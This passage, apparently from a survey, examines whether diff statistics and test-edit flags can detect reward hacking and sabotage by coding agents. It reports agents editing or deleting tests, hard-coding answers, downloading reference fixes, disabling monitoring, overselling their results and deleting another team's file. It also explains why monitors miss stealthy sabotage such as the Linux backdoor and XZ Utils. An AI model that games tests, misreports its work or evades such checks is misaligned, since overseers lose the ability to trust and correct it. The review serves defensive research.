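More capable agents made far fewer test edits for the flag to detect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial agents on 154 hard programming problems. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that ran them. It could edit all of these files but was not told about a set of held-out tests.

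Codex and Claude Code never touched the test files. Gemini deleted the test script in five runs according to the results table and the appendix (six according to the main text), each time after passing the tests with a correct solution. Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to Gemini being trained to clean up after itself, and class them as undesirable but not as reward hacking.

In another run, Gemini changed the test script to fix a supposed error in how it handled input and output, and also removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues count this as reward hacking, although the solution was correct and would have passed the original script. So only one of the six flagged runs was reward hacking by their definition, and none involved a wrong solution.

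Going by the reported percentages, the three agents hard-coded test cases in 13 runs, and the flag missed all of them. Its recall was therefore 1 in 14 (7 percent), compared with 98 percent for Qwen3-8B with editable tests. Most of the hard-coding happened on nine "ambiguous" problems, whose tests contained errors or rejected valid answers, and some of these were almost impossible to pass honestly. That makes the comparison between agents less certain.

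Held-out tests gave more useful warnings. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics (partial methods that happened to work on the visible cases), and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other heuristics, all Claude's, passed every held-out test. Claude sometimes hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so looking only at passing runs would have missed some of its attempts at reward hacking.

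Gabor and colleagues also tested LLM judges that read only the problem and the final solution. They compared the judges' verdicts with human decisions on 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, including 12 reward hacks. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Across all problems, GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 hacks and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the other runs. Most of its errors on the ambiguous problems were in cases where people could reasonably disagree.

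Those results are probably too optimistic. People reviewed only 27 runs, nearly all because an automatic check had flagged them, and Gabor and colleagues assumed the rest were honest. Contest solutions are also single short files with precise specifications, which probably makes hacks easier to detect. Zhong and colleagues, as described earlier, got much worse results from LLM monitors on SWE-bench.

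### Repairing a faulty test

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (August 2026) tested newer models on the nine ambiguous problems. Eight models attempted each problem five times in each of four set-ups, for 1,440 runs. The set-ups differed in whether the agent had a tool for reporting faulty tests and whether it received a written policy against reward hacking. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed either test file, even if its solution was correct.

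By that definition, 193 runs involved reward hacking. In 95 of them the agent edited a test file, so the flag would have caught about half. Without the tool or the policy, it would have caught 35 of 85, or 41 percent. Its precision depends almost entirely on the definition:

| What happened in the 95 runs with test edits | Runs |
|---|---|
| The solution was correct | 70 |
| The solution was wrong, but the edited tests passed it | 10 |
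| The solution was wrong but did not pass, or nobody could settle the case | 15 |

The flag's precision is 100 percent by definition if every test edit counts as cheating, but only 11 percent if cheating means getting a wrong solution past the tests. Most of the flagged agents seem to have solved the problem and then changed a test that rejected a valid answer. On a real project, a developer might welcome that change if the agent mentioned it.

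Only 3 of the 95 runs disclosed the test edit in the submitted answer. A flag can therefore be useful even when it is poor evidence of cheating, because the developer learns about a change to the tests that the agent left out. The developer could then ask why the test changed without having to judge the agent's honesty.

Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made 85 of the 95 edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview produced all ten wrong solutions that passed. The three OpenAI models made only one edit, but they lacked the text-editing tool that the others had. Gomez also included only models that had cheated in at least 8 percent of a first set of runs, so these rates are weak evidence about agents in general.

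### Seventeen rules and a 5.7 percent precision

The problems so far each involve one short program. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, looked for cheating on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs real projects. They had trained a small, 4-billion-parameter agent and wanted to know whether its rising scores came from reward hacking. They first used pattern-matching rules to search each run for suspicious material. Three language models then read the flagged runs and judged them by majority vote.

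The system has 17 numbered codes, RH1 to RH17. Some can lead to a verdict of cheating, while others only select runs for review or record problems such as an empty submission. They require quite different evidence:

| Evidence needed | Codes |
|---|---|
| The diff | Only test files changed (RH9); skip marker added to an existing test (RH10); empty submission (RH13) |
| The diff and a list of the hidden tests' files | Graded test weakened (RH6); other existing test weakened (RH7); any edit to a file that the grader replaces (RH8) |
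| The diff and a judgement about the code | Special case for the reported example (RH14); error hidden by catching every exception (RH15); new test that cannot fail (RH17) |
| The diff or the commands | Test runner or its settings changed (RH11) |
| The agent's commands and their results | Download of the real fix (RH1); download from a code-hosting site (RH2); search of the project's history (RH3); fix or hidden tests obtained (RH4, RH5); search for the issue number (RH16) |
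| The final message and the test output | Claim that tests passed without a passing run (RH12) |

The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs (22 percent), and the language models confirmed 31 of them. Precision was therefore 5.7 percent, or about 17 false alarms per confirmed attempt. Kim and colleagues designed the rules to be over-inclusive, so low precision was expected. The false alarms included runs in which agents read the project's earlier history to find the cause of a bug, downloaded data linked in the bug report, added regression tests, or handled an ordinary boundary condition.

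This precision is for the full set of rules, many of which check commands rather than diffs. False alarms aren't broken down by rule, so a simple test-edit flag might have been more or less precise than the full set. Recall is also unknown because the language models read only the flagged runs.

*FrogNano* gives different figures for confirmed attempts elsewhere. The 31 cases are 1.2 percent of the 2,499 runs, but in the main text the rules flagged 21.3 percent of runs and the judges confirmed 2.5 percent. The main text also puts the rate at no more than 3.0 percent for every version of the agent, while a figure caption gives 3.07 percent. According to the appendix, the analysis covers only the final version, but 2,499 is one less than the 2,500 runs needed for five versions to attempt each of the benchmark's 500 tasks once. The 3.07 percent would match 46 of 1,500 runs, which is three attempts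 at each task by one version.

The most likely explanation is that the figures come from different sets of runs or rounds of judging, but nothing in the paper confirms this. If 2.5 and 3.07 percent are shares of all runs, and the rules flagged about 21 percent of runs, precision would be about 12 to 14 percent instead of 5.7 percent. On any of these readings, the great majority of flags were false alarms.

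Kim and colleagues also conclude that none of the attempts helped the agent's score, because the grading program undid them. The program does restore the graded test files, and weakening those tests was the most common confirmed attempt. But the paper's appendix includes a counterexample, labelled effective. On a Django task, the agent downloaded the developers' pull request, which included the fix and part of the hidden tests, then submitted almost the same code and passed. The rules caught this run from its commands rather than its diff, which looked like the developers' own fix.

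The labels also have weaknesses. The three models that judged the runs agreed on 93 percent of judgements, but Kim and colleagues do not report any human check of the labels. They also told the models that most flagged runs were innocent and that a false accusation was worse than an abstention. These instructions make sense for a system that might accuse an agent of cheating, but they probably lower the number of confirmed cases and make the rules look less precise than they were.

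### Adapting a test or weakening it

A correct fix sometimes requires an agent to change old tests because they describe behavior the fix is meant to change. New features also need new tests, so the test-edit flag alone can be useless when the task asks for them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps for this reason. The study instead screened for removed assertions, added skip markers, and code that passed only with the agent's version of the tests.

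Even removing an assertion can be legitimate. Kim and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its functions for finding a minimum or maximum used to raise an error when called without values, and a test checked for that error. The developers' fix made the functions return a value instead. An agent that replaced the old assertion with one that checks this value was adapting the test to the intended behavior.

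They decide such cases by asking whether the reference patch would satisfy the new assertion. If so, the agent has adapted the test. If the new assertion accepts results that the reference patch would not produce, or no longer checks anything, the agent has weakened it. In the median example from the beginning, a correct function returns 2.5, so changing `== 2.5` to `in (2.5, 3)` weakens the test, which now also accepts 3.

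Changing it to `== 3` would be harder to classify. The new test is as strict as the old one but wrong, and the agent may believe that the median of an even-length list is the upper of the two middle values. Kim and colleagues say that about five of their judgements on weakened tests were borderline in this way. With only 31 confirmed attempts, deciding those cases differently could change the precision noticeably.

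Counting assertions won't resolve these cases either. In one run on scikit-learn, the agent added a test that every threshold was at most 1 or at least 0. Every number meets one of those conditions, so the test could never fail. A syntax-tree feature would still record an added assertion, which would make the tests look stronger. Kim and colleagues treat such a test as a possible honest mistake, since the agent may have written "or" where it meant "and". A count can also miss real checks. *Testing with Coding Agents* notes that a test can appear to contain no assertions because helper functions do all its checking.

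The syntax-tree features in *HACKTRACE* seem to handle adaptation much better, but they use information that a reviewer lacks. For some problems, Jiang and colleagues planted a wrong expected value in the visible tests. Several of the 15 features count changes to these planted cases separately from changes to the official ones, and one counts how often the model replaced a planted value with the correct one. Computing these features requires knowing in advance which tests are wrong. Kim and colleagues similarly rely on the reference patch to tell an adapted test from a weakened one. A reviewer on a live project has neither kind of information, and has to work out from the request what the code should do and then read the changed test.

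## How often does honest work set off the same flags?

A flag on any test change would go off for more than half of ordinary pull requests. *Testing with Coding Agents*, the Java study mentioned earlier, covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents took part in 18,375 of them, and nearly all of these agents were OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude Code. Of the pull requests with agents, 60.1 percent changed test code, compared with 59.4 percent of the others.

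The researchers identified agents by traces such as branch names and co-author lines, so the second group may include agents' work that left no trace. Nobody checked the pull requests for cheating either, but this has little effect on the result if cheating is rare. If 2 percent of them involved cheating and the flag went off for 90 percent of those, its rate on the honest ones would be (0.60 − 0.02 × 0.90) ÷ 0.98, or 59.4 percent instead of 60. The study also includes only merged work, which is a more serious limitation because reviewers may have already rejected or repaired the worst test edits.

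### Comparing agents and people within a project

The two overall percentages are almost equal, but within a typical project agents changed tests more often. For pull requests of the same size, the study estimates that 55.0 percent of those with agents changed tests, compared with 45.8 percent of people's. The pooled figures hide the difference because developers used agents more in projects where test changes are less common. An invented example with two projects shows how this works:

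| | Agents' pull requests | With test changes | People's pull requests | With test changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 60 | 48 (80%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Project B | 40 | 14 (35%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Both | 100 | 62 (62%) | 100 | 62 (62%) |

Agents change tests more often in both projects, but a larger share of their work is in project B, where few changes touch tests. In the real data, agents changed tests more often in 272 of the 391 projects and less often in 114.

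A reviewer usually works on one project, where the false-positive rate can be far from 60 percent. People change tests in less than 33 percent of their pull requests in the lowest third of projects, and in more than 69 percent in the highest third.

Larger pull requests are also more likely to change tests. At 10 lines, 30.4 percent of agents' pull requests and 20.9 percent of people's included test changes. At 1,000 lines, the figures were 90.6 and 85.3 percent. Large honest changes would therefore often trigger both a churn flag and a test-change flag, so the test-change flag adds little evidence when the churn flag has also gone off.

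### Edits to existing tests

Test tampering usually means editing or deleting existing tests rather than adding new ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* also compared individual test methods (functions that each run one test). It counted a test as linked to a change if the test called production code (the code being tested) that the same pull request altered.

| Ordinary event | With agents | People only | Share of what |
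|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to test code | 55.0% | 45.8% | All pull requests |
| Existing test modified, not linked | 44.9% | 52.8% | Pull requests that change both tests and production code |
| Existing test deleted, not linked | 4.6% | 7.2% | The same |
| At least one assertion removed or rewritten | 14.0% | 13.9% | Modified test methods |
| All of a test's own checks lost | 0.79% | 0.49% | Modified test methods |

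The first four rows are estimates for a typical project, and the last row shows raw shares. For pull requests of equal size, agents add tests more often than people do but modify and delete them less often. The researchers suggest this is because writing a new test is self-contained, while changing an old one requires working out what it checks and whether anyone still needs it. Developers may also give agents more of the tasks that need new tests.

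Agents therefore change tests more often, but when they do, they are less likely to edit an existing one. These differences roughly cancel out, and multiplying the shares gives a rough estimate that about a quarter of all pull requests in a typical project modify an existing test, with or without an agent. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out pull requests with both kinds of change whose only modified tests are linked ones. The test-edit flag would go off more often still, because it covers whole files and so also counts tests added to an existing file. Its false-positive rate on this kind of work is probably between 25 and 60 percent.

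A flag for deleted tests alone would go off much less often. By the same rough calculation, between 2 and 5 percent of agents' pull requests delete a test method. Many of these deletions are necessary. *Testing with Coding Agents* cites a 2012 study of six Java programs by Pinto, Sinha and Orso, in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code being tested no longer existed.

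It is unclear whether agents weaken tests more than people do. Agents removed or rewrote assertions about as often as people did, and added or rewrote them somewhat more often (in 23.5 percent of modified test methods, compared with 19.6 percent for people). Rewriting an assertion counts as both a removal and an addition, so neither the removal rate nor the addition rate shows whether the tests became stricter. But a flag for removed assertions would go off for about one in seven of the tests that people and agents normally modify.

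The clearest sign of weakening is a test that loses all its checks. This happened to 458 of the 57,858 test methods that agents modified and to 1,658 of the 336,752 that people modified, so the raw rate was about 60 percent higher for agents. But the study's statistical model estimates that in a typical project, agents are much less likely than people to remove all the checks. Both results can hold because the losses are concentrated in a few pull requests and projects. The model estimates that agents do worse than people in 22 percent of projects, and in seven projects the difference is clear.

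Some of these losses may also be refactoring, because the study would count a test as having lost its checks even if someone had only moved them into a helper function. The researchers did not inspect individual cases. They conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

### Mocks and large diffs

Changes that look like other exploits are also common in honest work. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript or TypeScript projects. Agents added or changed test files in 23 percent of their commits, compared with 13 percent for other commits. Both rates are far below the 60 percent for pull requests, partly because a pull request often contains several commits and counts if any one of them touches a test. A false-positive rate measured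 on commits therefore can't be applied to pull requests.

Hora and Robbes focused mainly on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. For example, a test of a payment page might replace the bank's server with an object that always returns "approved". Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of those by agents and 26 percent of the rest added mocks. That is about 8 percent of all ag

commits and 3 percent of all other commits. These figures pool all the projects, so part of the difference may reflect which projects use agents.

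A mock replaces a real function with one that gives a fixed answer, which is also how o3 tampered with METR's timer and evaluator. A syntax-tree feature that looks for replaced functions would therefore flag both. Ignoring test files would prevent it from flagging mocks there, but an agent could then hide a replacement in those files. Hora and Robbes are concerned about the quality of tests that rely on mocks, which may be easier to generate but worse at checking whether the real components work together.

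The size of honest diffs varies just as widely. *AIDev*, a dataset by Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents up to August 2025, with more detail on 33,596 of them from popular projects. Using that smaller set, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, calculated the median churn of each agent's closed pull requests:

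| Agent | Median churn without test changes | Median churn with test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 39 | 133 |
| Copilot | 49 | 323 |
| Devin | 78 | 335 |
| Cursor | 139 | 852 |
| Claude Code | 183 | 1,736 |

A cut-off of 500 lines would flag more than half of the pull requests with test changes from Claude Code and Cursor, but fewer than half of those from the other three agents. These figures may overstate the size of the final diffs because Haque and colleagues added up the churn of every commit, which counts a line twice if an agent rewrote it twice.

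The size of a change can also indicate whether an agent or a person wrote it. Ogenrwot and Businge compared the two groups using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random pull request from one group has a higher value than a random one from the other, minus the probability that it has a lower value. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts this to an AUC. People's pull requests deleted more lines, with a delta of 0.446, or an AUC of 0.72, and the AUC for churn is 0.66. The number of deleted lines distinguishes people from agents about as well as added lines predicted ordinary bugs. A detector trained on agents' cheating and people's honest work could therefore score well just by recognising agents.

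Even this pattern varies between studies. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, the agents' pull requests were larger, with a median of 93 changed lines compared with 52. The two studies used different projects and counted lines differently. The Java study ignored comments and blank lines and counted a modified line once instead of twice.

A large diff that fails doesn't usually point to misconduct either. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects closed 1,497 of 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude without merging them. Of 306 sampled from these, 53 had expired after inactivity, 23 came from agents that had broken down, 21 had failed automated checks and 18 had been superseded by another pull request. Only 17 were plainly incorrect or incomplete fixes.

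None of the 14 reasons is cheating, although Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for about half of the sample. The rejected fixes were often large. Excluding the breakdowns, their median churn ranged from 81 to 293 lines depending on the kind of reason, and was highest for technical problems such as failed checks. A detector trained with rejection as the label for bad behavior would therefore mostly learn to flag neglected, duplicated and broken work.

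### How common is misconduct in real use?

The number of false alarms per real case also depends on how common real cases are. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, has the best figures from everyday use. It examined about 8,600 real sessions between users and coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work.

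| Severe cases, share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Monitor evasion means the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, for instance by disabling tests or merging its own pull request. Overselling means it made the work sound more complete or better checked than it was. Severe cases had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use. Rates that included milder cases would be higher.

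Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed instructions. While developing these, Transluce had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. The team then reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions. This should have reduced false accusations, but the rates still depend on a model's judgement.

Neither category is the same as reward hacking, and many cases would leave no trace in a diff. An agent that merges its work without permission, or claims that a reviewer approved it, may submit ordinary code. Overselling concerns what the agent tells the user. Under Transluce's instructions, an agent that says the tests pass without having run them is overselling, whatever the code looks like.

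Even when the diff contains a trace, the flag may not help much. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent deleted a failing one, noted this in its private reasoning, and reported that it had converted the tests, including 16 in the same file. The test-edit flag would go off, but it would also have gone off if the agent had done the job properly, because the task was to edit tests. The deleted test would stand out only to someone who compared the diff with the agent's report.

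The low rates in Transluce's own sessions show that the base rate depends heavily on the setting. A rate of 0.0 percent in 3,671 sessions means at most one case, compared with about 95 in SWE-chat. The two sets of sessions involved different users and tasks, and Zhang doesn't establish why the rates differ. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data.

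Controlled tests give a much wider range. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. It averages the cheating rates from each scenario, so every scenario counts equally. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had a rate of 8.0 percent.

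Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than test tampering. It includes interfering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A source code diff would not show the deletion. The scenarios give each agent an opportunity to cheat, which many everyday tasks may not, so these rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how many pull requests involve cheating.

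Automated judges can also miss cases. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an LLM monitor to count cheating in its evaluations and treats the counts as lower bounds for that reason. The base rate for a given project is therefore uncertain, so it makes sense to test a flag against several possible base rates.

### From base rate to precision

A flag's precision can be calculated from the base rate π, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Among N changes, πN are bad, and the flag catches πrN of them. The other (1 − π)N are honest, and the flag wrongly catches (1 − π)fN of these. Dividing the bad flagged changes by all flagged changes cancels N:

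precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here are three illustrative cases for 10,000 changes:

| | Broad flag, π = 2% | Precise detector, π = 2% | Precise detector, π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (r) | 90% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| False-positive rate (f) | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Bad changes | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Bad changes flagged | 180 | 149 | 7.5 |
| Honest changes flagged | 5,880 | 98 | 100 |
| Precision | 3% | 60% | 7% |
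| Reviews per real case found | 34 | 1.7 | 14 |

The 2 percent is close to the rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat, and the 0.1 percent is close to the rates in Transluce's own sessions. The 60 percent comes from the Java pull requests, and the 90 percent is a generous guess. The precise detector has the recall that Jiang and colleagues' 22 features achieved at a 1 percent false-positive rate. No one has shown that those features would work as well on ordinary pull requests, where tests change for many more reasons than in programming contests.

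The broad flag is barely useful because one in 34 of the changes it flags is bad, compared with one in 50 of all changes. It flags 61 percent of changes, and reviewing those 6,060 at ten minutes each would take about 1,010 hours. Reviewing the precise detector's 247 flagged changes would take about 41 hours, but that detector would miss 51 of the 200 bad changes, while the broad flag would miss 20.

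The false-positive rate matters much more here than the recall. If the flag went off for only a quarter of honest changes, the low end of the estimate for existing tests, its precision would still be only 7 percent. Raising the recall to 100 percent at a false-positive rate of 60 percent would improve precision by less than half a percentage point. The reason is easier to see when the formula is written in terms of odds:

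precision ÷ (1 − precision) = π ÷ (1 − π) × r ÷ f

A flag multiplies the odds that a change is bad by r ÷ f, which is 1.5 for the broad flag and 74.6 for the precise one. Half of the flags are correct when r ÷ f equals (1 − π) ÷ π, which is 49 at a base rate of 2 percent and 999 at 0.1 percent. Since recall can't exceed 100 percent, reaching that level requires a false-positive rate below about 2 percent in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second.

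A stricter cut-off can help when cheating is rare. Jiang and colleagues' features found 44.0 percent of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, precision would be 31 percent, so reviewers would check about three flagged cases for each real one. The detector would still miss more than half of the shortcuts.

The same detector can also be far more precise for a model that cheats often than for one that rarely does. If Gray Swan's rates applied to diffs, 38 percent of the precise detector's flags would be correct for GPT-6.2 Astra and 99 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Precision measured in a test with frequent cheating is therefore a poor guide to precision for a model that rarely cheats.

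How precise a flag must be depends on what happens after it is raised, as with Meta's blocked diffs. The rules in *FrogNano* were workable at 5.7 percent precision because language models then reviewed the flagged cases.

### Cut-offs for each project and task type

Judging a change against similar work, instead of using one rule for everything, can reduce false alarms. Haque and colleagues' data show how much the type of task matters. The first two columns below give their figures for Copilot. The last column applies the formula, assuming a 2 percent base rate and 90 percent recall for every type of task.

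| Task | Share of Copilot's pull requests | Share that add or modify test files | Precision of a flag on such changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 33% | 48% | 4% |
| Bug fixes | 40% | 46% | 4% |
| Documentation | 9% | 6% | 23% |
| Writing tests | 3% | 74% | 2% |
| Other | 14% | 29% | 6% |

Flagging test edits is almost meaningless when the task is to write tests, but a documentation change that also edits a test is unusual enough to review. Flagging test edits only in documentation pull requests would reduce the share of all Copilot's pull requests flagged from about 41 percent to 0.5 percent.

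An agent probably has the least reason to tamper with tests when it is writing documentation, so the assumed base rate of 2 percent is likely too high for those tasks. Features and bug fixes account for most of the work and most of the false alarms, and knowing the task type barely improves precision for them. The task labels are also imperfect. A language model assigned them, and some pull requests labelled as test work touched no test file.

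For bug fixes and features, the flag has to be narrower, and the size of the change and its links to other code can both help narrow it. *Testing with Coding Agents* found that pull requests that change production code rarely delete tests if they have fewer than 100 changed lines. At 1,000 lines, 9.2 percent of agents' pull requests that change production code and 14.2 percent of people's delete a test that isn't linked to the production change. A deleted test is therefore more surprising in a small fix than in a large one. It is also more surprising if the code it tested is still there, although checking that requires a parser.

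For churn and other statistics that take a range of values, the cut-off can be a percentile of each project's own history. Suppose 99 percent of honest changes have a churn below 400 lines in one project and below 3,000 in another. A single cut-off of 1,000 lines for both would miss an abnormal 600-line change in the first project and flag many normal changes in the second. Cut-offs of 400 and 3,000 would give both projects a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Jiang and colleagues compared runs on the same problem for the same reason, but a percentile can also be used as a cut-off for new changes.

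The main difficulty is a lack of data. The 391 Java projects had an average of 292 pull requests each, of which only 47 involved agents. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, 47 honest changes would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so the 99th percentile would depend almost entirely on the largest change. Splitting the data by task type would make this worse. To be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent, a project would need about 3,000 honest changes with no false alarms.

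A common solution is to combine the project's own data with the average of other projects, giving the project's data more weight as its history grows. *Testing with Coding Agents* uses a statistical model of this kind. In a simple version, if a share p of a project's n changes edit tests and the average share in other projects is q, the estimate is (np + kq) ÷ (n + k), where k sets how much the average counts. With k = 20 and q = 25 percent, a new project in which 6 of 10 changes edited tests would get an estimate of (6 + 5) ÷ 30, or 37 percent. After 200 changes at the same rate, the estimate would be 57 percent.

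Cut-offs also need regular updates. In the popular projects that Haque and colleagues studied, the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified tests rose from 31 percent in January 2025 to 52 percent in July. A cut-off based on January's work would have produced many more false alarms by July. But if some of the recent changes involved undetected cheating, that cheating would count as normal under the new cut-off.

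Local cut-offs control the false-positive rate, but they don't make cheating easier to distinguish from honest work on the same kind of task. If copied fixes have the same statistics as honest ones, recall equals the false-positive rate, and the formula gives a precision of π, the same as flagging changes at random.

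## Can diff statistics reveal deliberate sabotage?

Sabotage is harder than reward hacking to detect from diff statistics, mainly because a saboteur has more freedom. An agent that cheats is trying to pass tests it can't or won't pass honestly, and several ways of doing that leave a trace in the statistics. A saboteur can write code, like the median function that discards duplicates, that passes every test and does harm only in a case nobody tested. A saboteur also wants the change to look normal, and can easily control its size, how much it deletes and which files it touches.

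In the best-documented cases, people attacked open-source projects. These cases show what deliberate harm can look like in a diff, but there are too few to establish what is typical.

### Small changes that looked like repairs

In November 2003, someone tried to put a backdoor, a hidden way to gain control, into the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. McVoy (2003) posted the diff to the kernel developers' mailing list in *BK2CVS problem*. The diff added two lines to one source file, deleted none and changed no tests, so its churn was 2 and its deletion ratio was 0.

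Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that even an expert who read the added lines casually would have taken them for harmless error checking. But they had one equals sign where a comparison in C needs two, so the code gave a program the administrator's rights rather than checking whether it had them. The correct comparison would have produced the same line counts in the diff. A parser could have found the assignment inside a condition, but C programmers sometimes write such assignments on purpose.

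The developers kept a master copy of the code in one system and a duplicate in another, and every approved change included a link to its approval record. McVoy noticed the change because it appeared in the duplicate without that link, not because of its size. Someone had apparently broken into the server and inserted it there. Ten years later, nobody knew who had done it.

Wu and Lu, at the University of Minnesota, later tried something similar as an experiment. Their 2021 paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, which they withdrew, studies what they call hypocrite commits, small patches that fix a minor problem while creating a serious one. They work because some flaws need several conditions at once. For example, a "use-after-free" flaw occurs when a program releases memory and then uses it. If the kernel already contains the use, a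 patch only has to add the release.

Wu and Lu found more than 6,000 places in the kernel where a patch could complete a partly formed flaw. Whether a patch does so depends on code outside the diff, so no count taken from the diff can show it. In one accidental case they describe, a developer added a single line that released a device after an error. This is normally good practice, but another function then released the same memory again, and the flaw remained in the kernel for five years. The diff statistics would have been the same if a saboteur had submitted that line.

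In August 2020, the researchers sent kernel developers five patches under false names. One was an ordinary bug fix and three contained real bugs, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, which quotes the news site LWN. The developers accepted none of the three, but not always because they had noticed the bug. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, when the experiment became widely known in 2021, the developers re-reviewed 435 commits linked to the University of Minnesota. They selected the commits by origin because nothing measurable in the diffs would have narrowed the search.

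Diff statistics can reveal sabotage only if malicious patches have features that innocent buggy patches lack. In a comment on *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), the commenter viro questioned whether malicious intent gives patches "some recognizable features" of this kind, and asked for evidence. The 2003 backdoor and the hypocrite commits suggest that a careful author can avoid them.

### Why accidents are a poor guide to size

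Researchers have much more data on accidental vulnerabilities than on deliberate sabotage, and accidental vulnerabilities tend to come from larger changes. Meneely and colleagues reported this link in 2013, and Wu and Lu's figures for the kernel are consistent with it. Wu and Lu define a minor patch as one that changes fewer than 30 lines and adds no features. Only 9.8 percent of the kernel vulnerabilities they traced came from minor patches, although earlier studies had found that more than 70 percent of bug fixes change fewer than 30 lines. The gap is large, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the second covers only bug fixes.

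Flagging changes of 30 lines or more could therefore catch as many as 90 percent of these accidental vulnerabilities, but it would miss the 2003 backdoor and, by definition, every hypocrite commit. A model that ranks changes by lines added would be worse than one that ignores such sabotage, because reviewers would look at those changes last.

Flagging small changes instead would not solve the problem. Even if this method flagged every act of sabotage, it would also flag more than 70 percent of honest bug fixes, so a flag would multiply the odds that a fix was sabotage by at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4.

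Sabotage doesn't have to be small either. Wu and Lu assume that the attacker is an outsider, who couldn't get a large change accepted. The kernel's stable versions also don't accept patches of more than 100 lines. A trusted contributor has more freedom. In 2018, the owner of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, gave extra rights to a contributor who then made event-stream depend on a malicious package. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the commit adding this dependency touched four files, compared with an average of 1.69 for the same author.

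A coding agent that writes whole features is more like this contributor than like a stranger who sends in a small fix. Its sabotage could be a two-line edit or one wrong condition in a 2,000-line feature. A size check would flag the second case, but it would also flag the same feature without the sabotage.

### Backdoors that line counts miss

Some attacks avoid the parts of a project that diff statistics measure. In 2024, attackers inserted a backdoor into XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many other programs rely on. The backdoor weakened the login checks of OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, note that odd performance, rather than a code review, led to its discovery.

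The attackers hid part of the backdoor in binary files that looked like test data for the compression tools. Git doesn't count lines in binary files, so these added nothing to churn. A flag for edits to existing test files would not have triggered when the attackers first added them. A flag for any new test file would have, but it would also trigger on legitimate changes, since a compression project has good reasons to add compressed files to its tests.

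The script that activated the backdoor was in the release packages that users downloaded but not in the project's repository, so no commit diff could have shown it. Comparing the release package with the repository would have revealed the script, along with many harmless differences, because release packages often include files that build tools generate.

Two earlier attacks left no trace in the repository. In 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the servers that distributed ProFTPD and vsFTPd, two file-transfer programs, and replaced the official releases with backdoored versions, which users could download for several days. The attackers who broke into PHP's code server in 2021 did leave malicious commits in the project's history, and its developers found them before the next release.

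### Looking for unusual commits

Gonzalez and colleagues built Anomalicious to find malicious commits without reading the code. It uses five factors: unusual change properties, edits to sensitive files, the author's history with the files, links to rejected pull requests, and whether the author's record makes them seem trustworthy. It flags a commit only if it breaks a large enough share of the rules based on these factors.

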